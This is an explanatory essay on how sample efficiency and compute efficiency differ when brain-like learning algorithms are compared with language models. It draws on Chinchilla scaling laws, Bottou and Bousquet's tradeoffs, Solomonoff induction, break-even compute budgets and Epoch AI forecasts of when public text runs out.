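# Sample Efficiency and Compute Efficiency in Judging Brain-Like Learning Algorithms

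## What do sample efficiency and compute efficiency measure?

Sample efficiency measures how much data it takes to learn something, and compute efficiency measures how much arithmetic it takes. Both come up when people compare human learning with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people and models learn language from very different amounts of text.

A child encounters roughly 100 to 200 million words before adulthood. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, reaches the upper figure by assuming about 2,000 words an hour. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are units of text about three quarters of an English word long. On Patel's figures, ten trillion tokens is about 50,000 times as much language as a person encounters, and 200 trillion is a million times as much.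 Counting what the child sees as well as hears would shrink the ratio considerably, but the child still learns language from far fewer words.

Many people conclude that the brain runs a more efficient algorithm. In *More learning, less data*, the machine-learning researcher Albert Gu argues more carefully that human learning shows some algorithm, training objective, architecture or mixture of these can learn more sample-efficiently than current models do. That is hard to dispute, but it concerns only data and leaves open how many operations the brain performs on each word it hears. People often make the stronger claim that a brain-like algorithm (a learning method that works on the principles by which the human brain learns, whatever hardware runs it) would also take less compute to train than a language model. Supporting that claim requires a count of operations, which the word counts don't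 provide.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and FLOPs

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The loss measures the model's average prediction error. It is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to giving the right token a chance of about one in 27.

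The number of tokens per word varies a little with the text. The corpus used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contains 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. Patel treats words and tokens as the same thing, which is harmless when the quantities being compared differ by five orders of magnitude. The distinction between new and repeated tokens does matter. A count of unique tokens includes each distinct text once, however often the model trains on it. An epoch is one full pass over the training data, so a model that trains for four epochs on a billion unique tokens processes four billion tokens.

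A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. The plural FLOPs is a total, while FLOPS with a capital S is a speed, measured in operations per second. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) warns against confusing them. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) notes that some researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, so a factor of two between papers may come from how they count.

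### Two definitions and a fixed target

Sample efficiency is how little real data a method needs to reach a stated level of performance. Compute efficiency is how few arithmetic operations it needs in total to reach that level. Kaplan and colleagues call large models more sample-efficient than small ones in this sense, because the large models reached the same performance with fewer data points and fewer training steps.

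Both definitions depend on the stated level of performance. Dehghani and colleagues observe that even if method A reaches some quality twice as fast as method B, B may reach a slightly higher quality sooner, or A may never reach it. In their example, an image classifier improved faster on a short training schedule than on a long one, but levelled off at a much lower quality. For the same reason, they reject claims that a method is "almost as good at a fraction of the training cost", since perhaps nobody has tuned the other method to use fewer training resources, and it might win if someone did.

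The comparison with the child is difficult because a person and a language model do not end up with the same abilities. The model has learned more facts and programming languages than anyone alive, while the person can pick up an unfamiliar job from a handful of examples. The ratio of their word counts is therefore only a rough measure of relative sample efficiency. It would be exact if both had stopped learning at the same level on the same test.

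A measure of sample efficiency must also specify when counting starts. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He adds that self-driving cars have needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more data, even when the teenager's roughly 16 years of accumulated physical intuition are counted. Counting those 16 years instead of the 20 hours increases the person's sample size by a factor of thousands. The same ambiguity applies to language models, since a trained model can often pick up a new notation from a single example in its prompt, which an untrained model could not do.

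### Total computation is samples times computation per sample

The two measures are linked by an identity. If $D$ is the number of real samples a method uses and $c$ is the computation it spends on each, its total computation is

$$C = D \times c.$$

For a standard transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, Kaplan and colleagues derived $c$ from the structure of the network. To process one token the model multiplies by nearly every parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then requires a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much again. Two plus four is six, so a model with $N$ parameters costs about $6N$ FLOPs per token in training. (The estimate omits a cost that grows with the length of text in view, which is small when the text is short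 relative to the width of the network.)

Total training computation is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens processed. If a model with $N$ parameters trains for $R$ epochs on $U$ unique tokens (the samples), the total is about $6NUR$, or $6NR$ per sample. Repeating the data increases the computation per sample without changing the number of samples.

Two DeepMind models illustrate the identity. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. The rule gives similar totals of about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs for Gopher and $6 \times 10^{23}$ for Chinchilla. Gopher used four times as much compute per token, but *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported that Chinchilla beat it across a wide range of tests. Using more compute on each sample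 therefore does not guarantee a better result than using the same compute to train on more text.

To compare a challenger with the standard method at the same performance, two factors suffice. The data-saving factor $s$ is how many times less real data the challenger needs. The compute-per-sample factor $k$ is how many times more operations it spends on each real sample. The challenger's total is then

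$$\frac{D}{s} \times kc = \frac{k}{s}\,C,$$

so it saves computation when $k$ is smaller than $s$ and costs extra when $k$ is larger. With invented numbers:

| Method | Real samples | Operations per sample | Total operations | $s$ | $k$ | $k/s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Saves data and computation | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Saves data, spends computation | 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
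| Spends data, saves computation | 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Spends data and computation | 2,000 | 30 | 60,000 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |

A method can use more compute per sample without using more compute overall. The method with $s = 10$ and $k = 2$ uses twice as much compute per sample but only a fifth as much in total, because it needs a tenth as many samples.

Comparing the child's 200 million words with a model's 20 trillion training tokens suggests an $s$ of around 100,000, subject to the caveats already mentioned about targets and starting points. An algorithm that captured that whole advantage would use less compute than the model if its $k$ were below 100,000 and more if its $k$ were higher, but we can't tell which from the word counts.

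### The Chinchilla scaling law

For language models there is a formula that predicts how performance depends on size and data, so one can trade them off on paper. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final loss $L$ with what people now call the Chinchilla scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

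Here $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which corresponds to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain for a reader who knew everything about how people write. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by limited size, since even a perfectly trained transformer with $N$ parameters falls short of the ideal. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by limited training, since the model has taken a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The models in these experiments never went through their whole corpus, so $D$ includes no repeated passes over the same text.

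The constants in the original paper were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the formula, and traced the discrepancy to rounding and to an optimiser that had stopped too early. Their version is

$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}.$$

For Chinchilla, this gives penalties of about 0.08 each for size and data, and a loss of 1.97. The penalties are nearly equal because minimising $L$ for a fixed budget $6ND$ roughly balances them, which at this scale means about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio changes with the budget $C$ as $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$, so it barely moves because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are almost the same.

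The formula also shows how much extra computation is needed to save data in the simplest way, by training a model larger than the compute-optimal size. Halving the tokens while holding the loss at Chinchilla's level requires about 2.4 times the parameters, so $s$ is 2, $k$ is 2.4 and the total computation rises by about a fifth. Quartering the tokens requires about 15 times the parameters and nearly four times the total computation. Somewhat past $s = 7$, no number of parameters can compensate, because the data penalty alone is then as large as Chinchilla's data and parameter penalties combined.

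Patel makes the same argument with the original constants, gets a ceiling of about ten, and infers that people must be on a different scaling curve, since their advantage is at least in the thousands. The existence of a ceiling looks fairly solid for this family of models, because it follows from adding the penalties, and the earlier formula of Kaplan and colleagues has one too. Its exact height is less certain. Nobody has trained a model anywhere near infinite size, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) includes tests in which the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs grew. The ceiling also applies only to saving data by enlarging the model while keeping the architecture and training recipe fixed, and a different recipe could have different constants.

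The same constants imply that a compute-optimal run needs only about half of Chinchilla's computation to reach a loss 1 percent higher. Anyone who treats two methods as "about equal" at that tolerance could therefore report a twofold saving that came from the tolerance rather than from a better method.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss with a given amount of training compute. Developers often go far above this ratio because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. Matching Chinchilla's loss with a model half the size takes about 2.6 times as many tokens. The tens of trillions of tokens in the comparison with the child therefore overstate what the method needs, because part of that total reflects developers' choice to train on more text while it was plentiful.

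### Real and imagined samples

A sample, as defined above, is a distinct piece of real data, such as a sentence someone wrote, a game played under the actual rules, or an hour of driving on a real road. Some methods get much more learning out of each sample. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards and also learns a model of its world, which it can then use to plan or practise without acting in the world. Whether to count this practice as data has caused much confusion.

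AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself board games such as chess and Go by playing against itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, puts the number of games at 40 million. He imagines someone showing that AlphaZero needed only 100 games with an external simulator, enough to learn the rules, and could have played the other 39,999,900 "in its head". He says this would be interesting, but the 40 million games would still be a very important fact about how AlphaZero works.

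The number of real samples falls by a factor of 400,000 and the computation per real sample rises by the same factor, so $k/s$ is 1 and the total computation is unchanged. (In practice it would be somewhat higher, since the program would have to learn and run its own simulator.) By the definition used here, the second AlphaZero is far more sample-efficient than the first but no more compute-efficient. Repeats, replay of stored experience, search and imagined games all count as computation per sample.

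Whether the change counts as progress depends on the goal. Byrnes grants that moving practice into imagination is exactly what an engineer needs when computation is plentiful and data is strictly limited, as with a robot that breaks when it falls over. He thinks such tricks are somewhat beside the point for someone who wants to know how brains differ from networks. A person who replays yesterday's conversation or plays chess in their head has mostly stopped attending to their senses. On his view, the replay replaces incoming data rather than adding to it, so it does not give human learners millions of extra games.

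A decent reply to this is that nobody knows how much rehearsal happens outside awareness. The hippocampus, a structure central to memory, replays past experience, and solutions to hard problems sometimes come to people unprompted after days of apparently thinking about something else. Byrnes suspects that the hippocampus broadcasts a memory so widely that the person would be conscious of it, but he is unsure whether neuroscientists agree. The disagreement seems to be about the size of the brain's $k$. The child heard the same number of words either way, so that number can't be used to settle the disagreement.

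### Other things called efficiency

Several other quantities are called efficiency, and they can rank the same methods differently. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* lists common ones.

*Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) lists electricity use separately from FLOPs. An algorithm performs the same operations on an old chip and a new one, but the new chip may use much less energy. Much of the brain's energy efficiency could likewise come from its hardware. A brain-like algorithm would probably run on ordinary chips, so we can't infer how many operations it would need from the brain's low energy use.

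The compute needed to run a trained model is a separate measure. Producing or reading a token takes only the forward pass, about $2N$ operations. Dehghani and colleagues cite estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that running trained models makes up 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning work. A method can use compute inefficiently in training but need little to run, which is the tradeoff developers aim for when they train small models for a long time.

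Parameter efficiency is how much performance a method gets from a given number of parameters. Dehghani and colleagues compare two transformer variants that rank in opposite order by parameter count and by FLOPs. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters at every layer, so it has few parameters but still does the arithmetic for every layer. The Switch Transformer stores a huge number of parameters but routes each token through a small part of them, so it looks inefficient by parameter count and efficient by FLOPs. (For such a model, the $N$ in $6N$ should include only the parameters that each token uses.) The brain may also look inefficient by parameter count. Patel estimates that it has 100 trillion synapses, against roughly 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model, but this comparison relies on the very uncertain assumption that one synapse is worth about one parameter.

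Elapsed time is the most common proxy for computation. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on fixed hardware. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the time from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 2 minutes 20 seconds, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) records 81.2 seconds in May 2026. Some of the gains come from needing fewer training steps. Others come from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips, which save time without necessarily reducing the number of operations. Time and computation can also move in opposite directions. Kaplan and colleagues found that processing more text in parallel at each step shortens training by reducing the number of steps, but beyond a certain batch size it increases the total number of operations needed to reach the same loss.

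## When does a method that needs less data but more computation win?

If a method's compute-per-sample factor $k$ is larger than its data-saving factor $s$, it needs more total computation than the standard method. It can still be the better choice when data runs out before computation does. Learning theorists had mostly studied how many examples a method needs, and paid much less attention to computation, until Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet (2007) analyzed both limits together in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*.

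"The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning", by Bottou and Bousquet, considers a learner with a maximum number of examples and a maximum computing time. A problem is small-scale if the examples run out first and large-scale if the time does, so dataset size alone doesn't determine which it is. Learning from a million documents can be a small-scale problem for someone with a week of computing time and a large-scale one for someone who needs an answer in a second.

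### Three sources of error

Training searches a family of functions, such as all possible parameter settings of a given network, for one that does well on the examples. Bottou and Bousquet split the gap between the result and the best possible predictor into three parts:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{app}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{est}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}.$$

The approximation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{app}}$ is there because even the best function in the family may fall short. A straight line fits a curve badly however many points one collects. The estimation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{est}}$ comes from having a finite sample, since the function that fits the sample best usually differs a bit from the one that would do best on everything. The optimisation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ comes from stopping the search before it has found the best fit to the sample. (In the Chinchilla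 law, the parameter term is roughly an approximation error. The data term mixes estimation and optimisation, because in those experiments each new token was also more training.)

A larger family of functions lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error and takes longer to search. More examples lower the estimation error but also take longer to process. When the number of examples is the limit, the learner can run the optimiser until the optimisation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ is negligible, so the result depends only on how well the method uses its sample. When computing time is the limit, fitting the current examples more precisely leaves less time to process new ones.

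This explains why stochastic gradient descent succeeds even though it is a crude optimiser. Ordinary gradient descent goes through all $n$ examples before each adjustment of the parameters, so with $d$ parameters each step takes about $nd$ operations. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts them after a single randomly chosen example, which takes about $d$ operations. To get ten times closer to the best fit, ordinary gradient descent needs a fixed number of extra steps, while the stochastic version needs ten times as many. But a stochastic step takes the same amount of computation however large the dataset is.

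What matters is the time to reach a given error on new data, and there the ranking reverses. For an excess error of $\varepsilon$, Bottou and Bousquet derive times proportional to

$$\frac{d^2\kappa}{\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}}\log^2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for ordinary descent and }\ \frac{d\,\nu\kappa^2}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for stochastic descent.}$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how poorly conditioned the problem is, $\nu$ measures how noisy it is, and $\alpha$, between ½ and 1, describes how fast the estimation error shrinks as examples accumulate. Reducing the target error tenfold multiplies the stochastic method's time by ten and the ordinary method's time by between ten and a hundred, ignoring logarithmic factors. The ordinary method wastes computation because it fits the sample precisely, when the sample only approximates the population it came from. The proof assumes a single best parameter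 setting and a simple family of functions, so it doesn't strictly apply to neural networks.

In a 2011 expanded version of their paper, Bottou and Bousquet tested the idea on the task of sorting 781,265 documents by topic. An established solver called SVMLight took 23,642 seconds and got 6.02 percent of the test documents wrong. Stochastic gradient descent reached the same error rate in 1.4 seconds. With only one second to train, a more careful optimiser did much better on a random 30,000 documents than on the full set. Stochastic gradient descent on the full set reached the same performance even faster.

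*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2018) describes stochastic gradient descent as the core strategy for large-scale problems, and language models are trained with variants of it. In the summary of a 2007 tutorial, *The Tradeoffs of Large-scale Learning*, Bottou wrote that networked computers had made data cheap to collect and that computing time had become the bottleneck. The standard method therefore comes from a period when computation was scarce. If data became scarce instead, methods that had performed worse under limited computation would be worth reconsidering.

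Bottou and Bousquet also point out that the brain learns from continuous streams of perception on a limited supply of sugar, which suggests to them that there are learning algorithms whose computing time grows roughly in proportion to the data. That seems plausible, but it only implies that the computation per sample stays roughly constant as samples accumulate, and that constant could still be enormous.

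### Trading data for runtime

Chandrasekaran and Jordan (2012), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs via Convex Relaxation*, fix an acceptable error and ask which combinations of data and runtime achieve it. Each method can then be plotted as a point, with samples on one axis and runtime on the other. There is no reason to use a method that needs more of both than another does. The remaining methods form a frontier, along which using less data requires more runtime and using less runtime requires more data.

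One of their examples is a table of signs. Suppose that each of 1,000 people holds one of two opinions, and a table records +1 for every pair who agree and −1 for every pair who differ. The table has $p$ = 1,000,000 entries, but the 1,000 opinions determine all of them. A statistician wants to recover the table from several copies that have random noise on every entry. She averages the copies and then replaces the average with the nearest point in a set that contains every possible true table. If the set fits the possible tables tightly, this removes more of the noise, so she needs fewer copies, but the nearest point can be very hard to compute.

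| Set | Noisy copies needed | Operations, by the methods considered |
|---|---|---|
| Cut polytope (tightest) | $c_1\sqrt{p}$ | more than any fixed power of $p$ |
| Elliptope | $c_2\sqrt{p}$ | about $p^{2.25}$ |
| Nuclear norm ball | $c_3\sqrt{p}$ | about $p^{1.5}$ |
| Euclidean ball (loosest) | about $p$ | about $p^{2}$ |

The constants satisfy $c_1 < c_2 < c_3$. Moving from the nuclear norm ball to the elliptope reduces the number of copies needed by a fixed fraction. With a million entries, and ignoring constants, it takes about 30,000 times as many operations. *On statistics, computation and scalability* (Jordan, 2013) gives the elliptope a lower exponent of 7/4, which makes the multiple about 30. The extra computation is worthwhile if there are no more noisy copies, but not if another is easy to get.

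Chandrasekaran and Jordan found the same pattern in several related problems, where increasing the data by a constant factor often greatly reduced the computation needed. However, they studied only noise removal, and they note that the speedups in earlier work on classifiers required substantially more data.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that takes sample efficiency to its limit. It considers every program that could have produced the sequence seen so far and predicts the next bit by averaging their predictions, with shorter programs getting more weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces these two ideas to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the data, and William of Ockham, who preferred simple ones.

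Solomonoff proved that this predictor's expected total error is limited, even over an infinite sequence. If the sequence comes from a computable process whose shortest description is $K$ bits long, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities that the next bit is a 1 have an expected sum of at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}K\ln 2$. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this limit is about 347, so on average fewer than 1,400 predictions in the whole infinite sequence are off by 0.5 or more.

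But no computer can run it. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) cites Solomonoff's further result that any predictor with this guarantee must be incomputable. Given any computable predictor, someone can write a program that outputs, at each step, whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. The predictor then gives the actual bit a probability of at most one half every time, so its total error grows without limit.

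So $s$ is huge and $k$ is infinite, and no computing budget is large enough. Solomonoff nevertheless held in 2009, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that incomputability "in no way inhibits" practical prediction. One can approximate the ideal, for example with the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002. It also penalises programs for running time, which makes the predictions computable but worse. But an approximation has a finite $k$ and a smaller $s$, so one has to compare the two as for any other method, and the guarantee for the ideal version doesn't settle that comparison.

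### The break-even budget

For a challenger with finite factors, we can work out how much computation makes it the better choice. Suppose the standard method spends $c$ operations on each token and has a stock of $S$ unique tokens. Measure any result by the number of fresh tokens the standard method would need to reach it. With a computing budget $C$, the two methods get to

$$\text{standard: } \min\!\left(\frac{C}{c},\ S\right) \qquad\qquad \text{challenger: } \min\!\left(\frac{s}{k}\cdot\frac{C}{c},\ sS\right).$$

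The standard method improves with more computation only until it has used all the text. The method that needs less data learns as much from each real token as the standard method would from $s$ tokens, and uses $kc$ operations on each one.

If $k$ is below $s$, the challenger is ahead at every budget. It saves data and computation, so it doesn't matter which of them is scarce. If $k$ is above $s$, the challenger is behind for as long as the standard method still has fresh text. After that the standard method stays at $S$, and the challenger overtakes it once $\frac{s}{k}\cdot\frac{C}{c}$ exceeds $S$, which means

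$$C > \frac{k}{s}\,cS.$$

For example, a challenger that needs a tenth of the data and uses 100 times the computation per token has $s = 10$ and $k = 100$. For a model with a trillion parameters, $c$ is about $6 \times 10^{12}$. With a stock of 300 trillion tokens, which is in line with forecasts of how much usable public text exists, the standard method runs out of text at $1.8 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. The challenger overtakes it at ten times that, $1.8 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP.

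Between those two budgets, more computation doesn't improve the standard method's results, but switching to the challenger would make them worse. A developer who has run out of data therefore still needs $k/s$ times the computation that used it up before a data-saving method wins.

The break-even budget is about 36 times the compute used to train xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That estimate is among the largest published, though newer models may well have used more. At Grok 4's scale, the challenger would lose even if it did everything its inventors claimed.

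| $s$ | $k$ | Challenger ahead above | Tokens it uses at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | any budget | – |
| 10 | 20 | $3.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP | 30 trillion |
| 10 | 100 | $1.8 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP | 30 trillion |
| 10 | 1,000 | $1.8 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP | 30 trillion |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | $1.8 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP | 3 billion |

The threshold depends on $s$ and $k$ only through their ratio. The method in the last row, which has roughly the data advantage that word counts suggest for a child, therefore overtakes the standard method at the same budget as the method with $s = 10$ and $k = 100$. Beyond that budget, the method with $s = 10$ can reach at most what the standard method would get from ten times the existing text, while the method with $s = 100{,}000$ could keep improving for far longer.

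The threshold is also proportional to the stock of data. For a specialist archive or a little-written language with only 3 billion tokens, the same challenger and the same trillion-parameter model would break even at $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train Grok 4. A data-saving method could therefore be the best choice for many small subjects long before it was useful for training a general model.

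### What the formula leaves out

The calculation holds model size fixed, which probably makes the threshold too low. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens require a model with 15 trillion parameters. That multiplies $c$ by 15 and raises the break-even budget to $2.7 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. A developer who has run out of text can also keep enlarging the model, so in practice the standard method can keep improving past $S$.

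It also treats $s$ and $k$ as constants. But when a developer saves data by enlarging a Chinchilla-style model, $k$ rises much faster than $s$ as the saving nears its maximum. Other methods could get better or worse with scale. The ratio $k/s$ measured on a small model is some evidence about a large one, but I expect it to be weak when the two runs differ in scale by several orders of magnitude.

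Developers can stretch their data as well, for instance by training on the same text several times. Suppose the standard method can get as much out of its $S$ tokens as it would from $rS$ fresh ones. The challenger can never get past the equivalent of $sS$, so it now needs $s$ greater than $r$ to win at all. The break-even budget rises $r$-fold too:

$$C > r\,\frac{k}{s}\,cS.$$

If $r$ were 5, the challenger with $s = 10$ and $k = 100$ would have to wait until $9 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, and a challenger with $s = 3$ would never catch up. (If the repeated passes are so inefficient that the standard method is still working through them at that budget, the challenger overtakes sooner.)

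A challenger that can stretch its data by the same factor only needs $s$ above 1, but the higher threshold still applies. The lower threshold holds only if the challenger's saving comes from something other than repetition. If it needs a tenth of the data because it goes over each text many times, its $s$ and $k$ already include the repeats, and the fair comparison is with a standard method that also repeats its data.

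### When data has a price

A fixed stock is an extreme case, since people can usually get more data by paying for it. Let each sample cost $p$ and each operation cost $q$. (This $p$ is a price and has nothing to do with the table of signs.) To reach a result that takes the standard method $D$ samples, the two methods cost

$$\text{standard: } pD + qcD \qquad\qquad \text{challenger: } \frac{pD}{s} + \frac{k}{s}\,qcD.$$

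Multiplying both by $s/D$ and rearranging, the challenger is cheaper when

$$p(s-1) > qc(k-s).$$

The left side is what the method that needs less data saves on data, and the right side is what it adds in computation. With $s = 10$ and $k = 100$, the condition becomes $p > 10qc$, so a sample must cost more than ten times as much as the computation the standard method uses on it.

Web text that a developer has already collected costs almost nothing per extra use, so the condition fails whenever $k$ is above $s$. Chandrasekaran and Jordan similarly conclude that when data is inexpensive, getting more of it may be more economical than processing a little of it on powerful computers.

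Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dollar buys $10^{18}$ operations and that writers charge 10 cents a word, or about 7.5 cents a token. Commissioned text then costs $75,000 per million tokens, far above the break-even price of $60 for the trillion-parameter model. Training on all 300 trillion free tokens costs the standard method $1.8 billion in computation, while the challenger would need $18 billion to do as well. The $16.2 billion difference would buy 216 billion commissioned tokens, less than 0.1% of the free stock. Unless commissioned text is vastly better than web text, treating the stock as a hard limit is a reasonable approximation.

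Saving data is most clearly worthwhile in robotics. Suppose a trial on a real robot costs a dollar in wear and supervision, and the standard method uses $10^{15}$ operations to learn from it, which cost a tenth of a cent at the same assumed price. A method that needed a tenth as many trials could use about 9,000 times as much computation on each one and still cost less overall. An algorithm could therefore be a sensible choice for a robot even if it would be a terrible one for a language model.

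### Does saving data have to cost computation?

A learner can get more out of each example without doing more work on it, as the table of signs shows. Using the Euclidean ball ignores the fact that a few hidden opinions generate the whole table. The nuclear norm ball builds in a preference for tables with this simple structure. With a million entries, and again ignoring constants, it needs about a thousandth as many copies and a thousandth as many total operations as the Euclidean ball. In the terms used here, $s$ is about 1,000 and $k$ is about 1.

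Most of the operations add up the noisy copies, so using fewer copies saves computation. Chandrasekaran and Jordan point out that someone with a million copies would do better to keep about a thousand, throw the rest away and use the nuclear norm ball.

Convolutional networks, which Bottou and colleagues describe as very effective for computer vision, are a more familiar case. They apply the same small filter at every position in an image, which reduces both the number of weights to estimate from the examples and the arithmetic for each example. A fully connected layer with 1,000 input pixels and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and does a million multiplications per image, while a filter five pixels wide has five weights and does about 5,000 multiplications.

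Bottou and Bousquet's three errors explain why this is possible. A built-in assumption shrinks the family of functions that training has to search, which lowers both the estimation error and the computing time. It also raises the approximation error, but only to the extent that the assumption is false. If the signs in the table had no common source, or if a pattern meant something different in each corner of the image, the narrower method would do worse, and more data wouldn't fix it.

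The tradeoff between data and computation holds among methods already on the frontier, and a method that isn't there yet can improve on both. Nobody knows how far today's language models are from the frontier. Statisticians can often prove how few samples a problem requires, but Chandrasekaran and Jordan note that comparable lower bounds on runtime are much harder to obtain, and they compare only the runtimes of particular algorithms. Even an established method can be far from the frontier. In the document-sorting experiment, SVMLight used the same data as stochastic gradient descent and made the same share of errors, but took about 17,000 times as long.

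## Is data or computation the scarcer input?

Using more computation to save data is worthwhile only where data runs out first. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites two growth rates from Epoch AI that underlie the worry that this will happen to language models. The amount of web text grows about 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining, the initial stage of training on general text, grows about fourfold. Under the Chinchilla law, the best number of training tokens grows roughly with the square root of the computation, so the text needed about doubles each year.

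Other estimates of compute growth are similar or slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that training compute for notable models of all kinds has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more money. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. These figures cover all of training, including the stages after pretraining, which have taken up a growing share of the compute.

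### How Epoch AI built its forecast

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that public text written by people contains about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that language models would first use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The paper is a full revision of one they posted under the same title in 2022.

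One estimate of the amount of text on the indexed web starts with the number of pages in Google's index, estimated at about 250 billion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives a total of about 440 trillion tokens. Simulating the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a wide interval because the index could contain anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages.

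| Raw stock | Trillion tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | – |
| Video | 1,350 | – |

Much of this text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from two filtering experiments that models can use 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. A fifth of the indexed web is about 100 trillion tokens. They then allowed for training on the same text several times, which earlier experiments suggested could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. They capped the multiple at five because reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make. Multiplying 100 trillion tokens by three to five gives the equivalent of 300 to 500 trillion.

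The 300 trillion tokens therefore already include repetition, and the amount of distinct usable text is closer to 100 trillion. The earlier break-even budgets don't change, because $rS$ is still 300 trillion, but a challenger that can't also reuse its data must reduce the data it needs by more than about threefold to win at all.

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year. The largest at the time had around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest sets would reach 300 trillion in just under four years.

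They also made a projection from forecasts of computing budgets. If a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, then $N = D/20$, and the budget $C = 6ND$ becomes $6D^2/20$, so

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}.$$

This projection matches the historical trend until around 2030 and then slows, because chips, electricity and money limit $C$. With the two projections weighted equally, the median projected year for running out of data was 2028, when the largest training runs would use about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP.

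When demand grows this fast, errors in the estimated stock of text shift the date of exhaustion only modestly. With 2.4-fold annual growth, finding ten times as much text would postpone exhaustion by about two and a half years. Adding the text on social media and messaging apps would postpone it by about a year and a half, and Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers could use much of that text because of privacy, quality and divided ownership. After looking at internet traffic, dead links and the number of internet users, they chose a loose range of 0 to 10 percent a year for the growth of the indexed web. Kim and colleagues use a growth factor of 1.03, which is in the lower half of that range. But even if the web grew by 20 percent a year instead of 10 for a decade, the extra growth would multiply the stock by only about 2.4, the factor by which training sets grew in a single year.

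### Overtraining and the 2022 forecast

The 2028 date assumes compute-optimal training, but many developers overtrain, using more than the optimal 20 or so tokens per parameter. Overtraining by a factor of five means using about 100 tokens per parameter. For the same computing budget, this makes the model $\sqrt{5}$ (about 2.2) times smaller and the dataset larger by the same factor. In the projections by Villalobos and colleagues, data then runs out in 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 makes the dataset ten times larger and moves the date to 2025.

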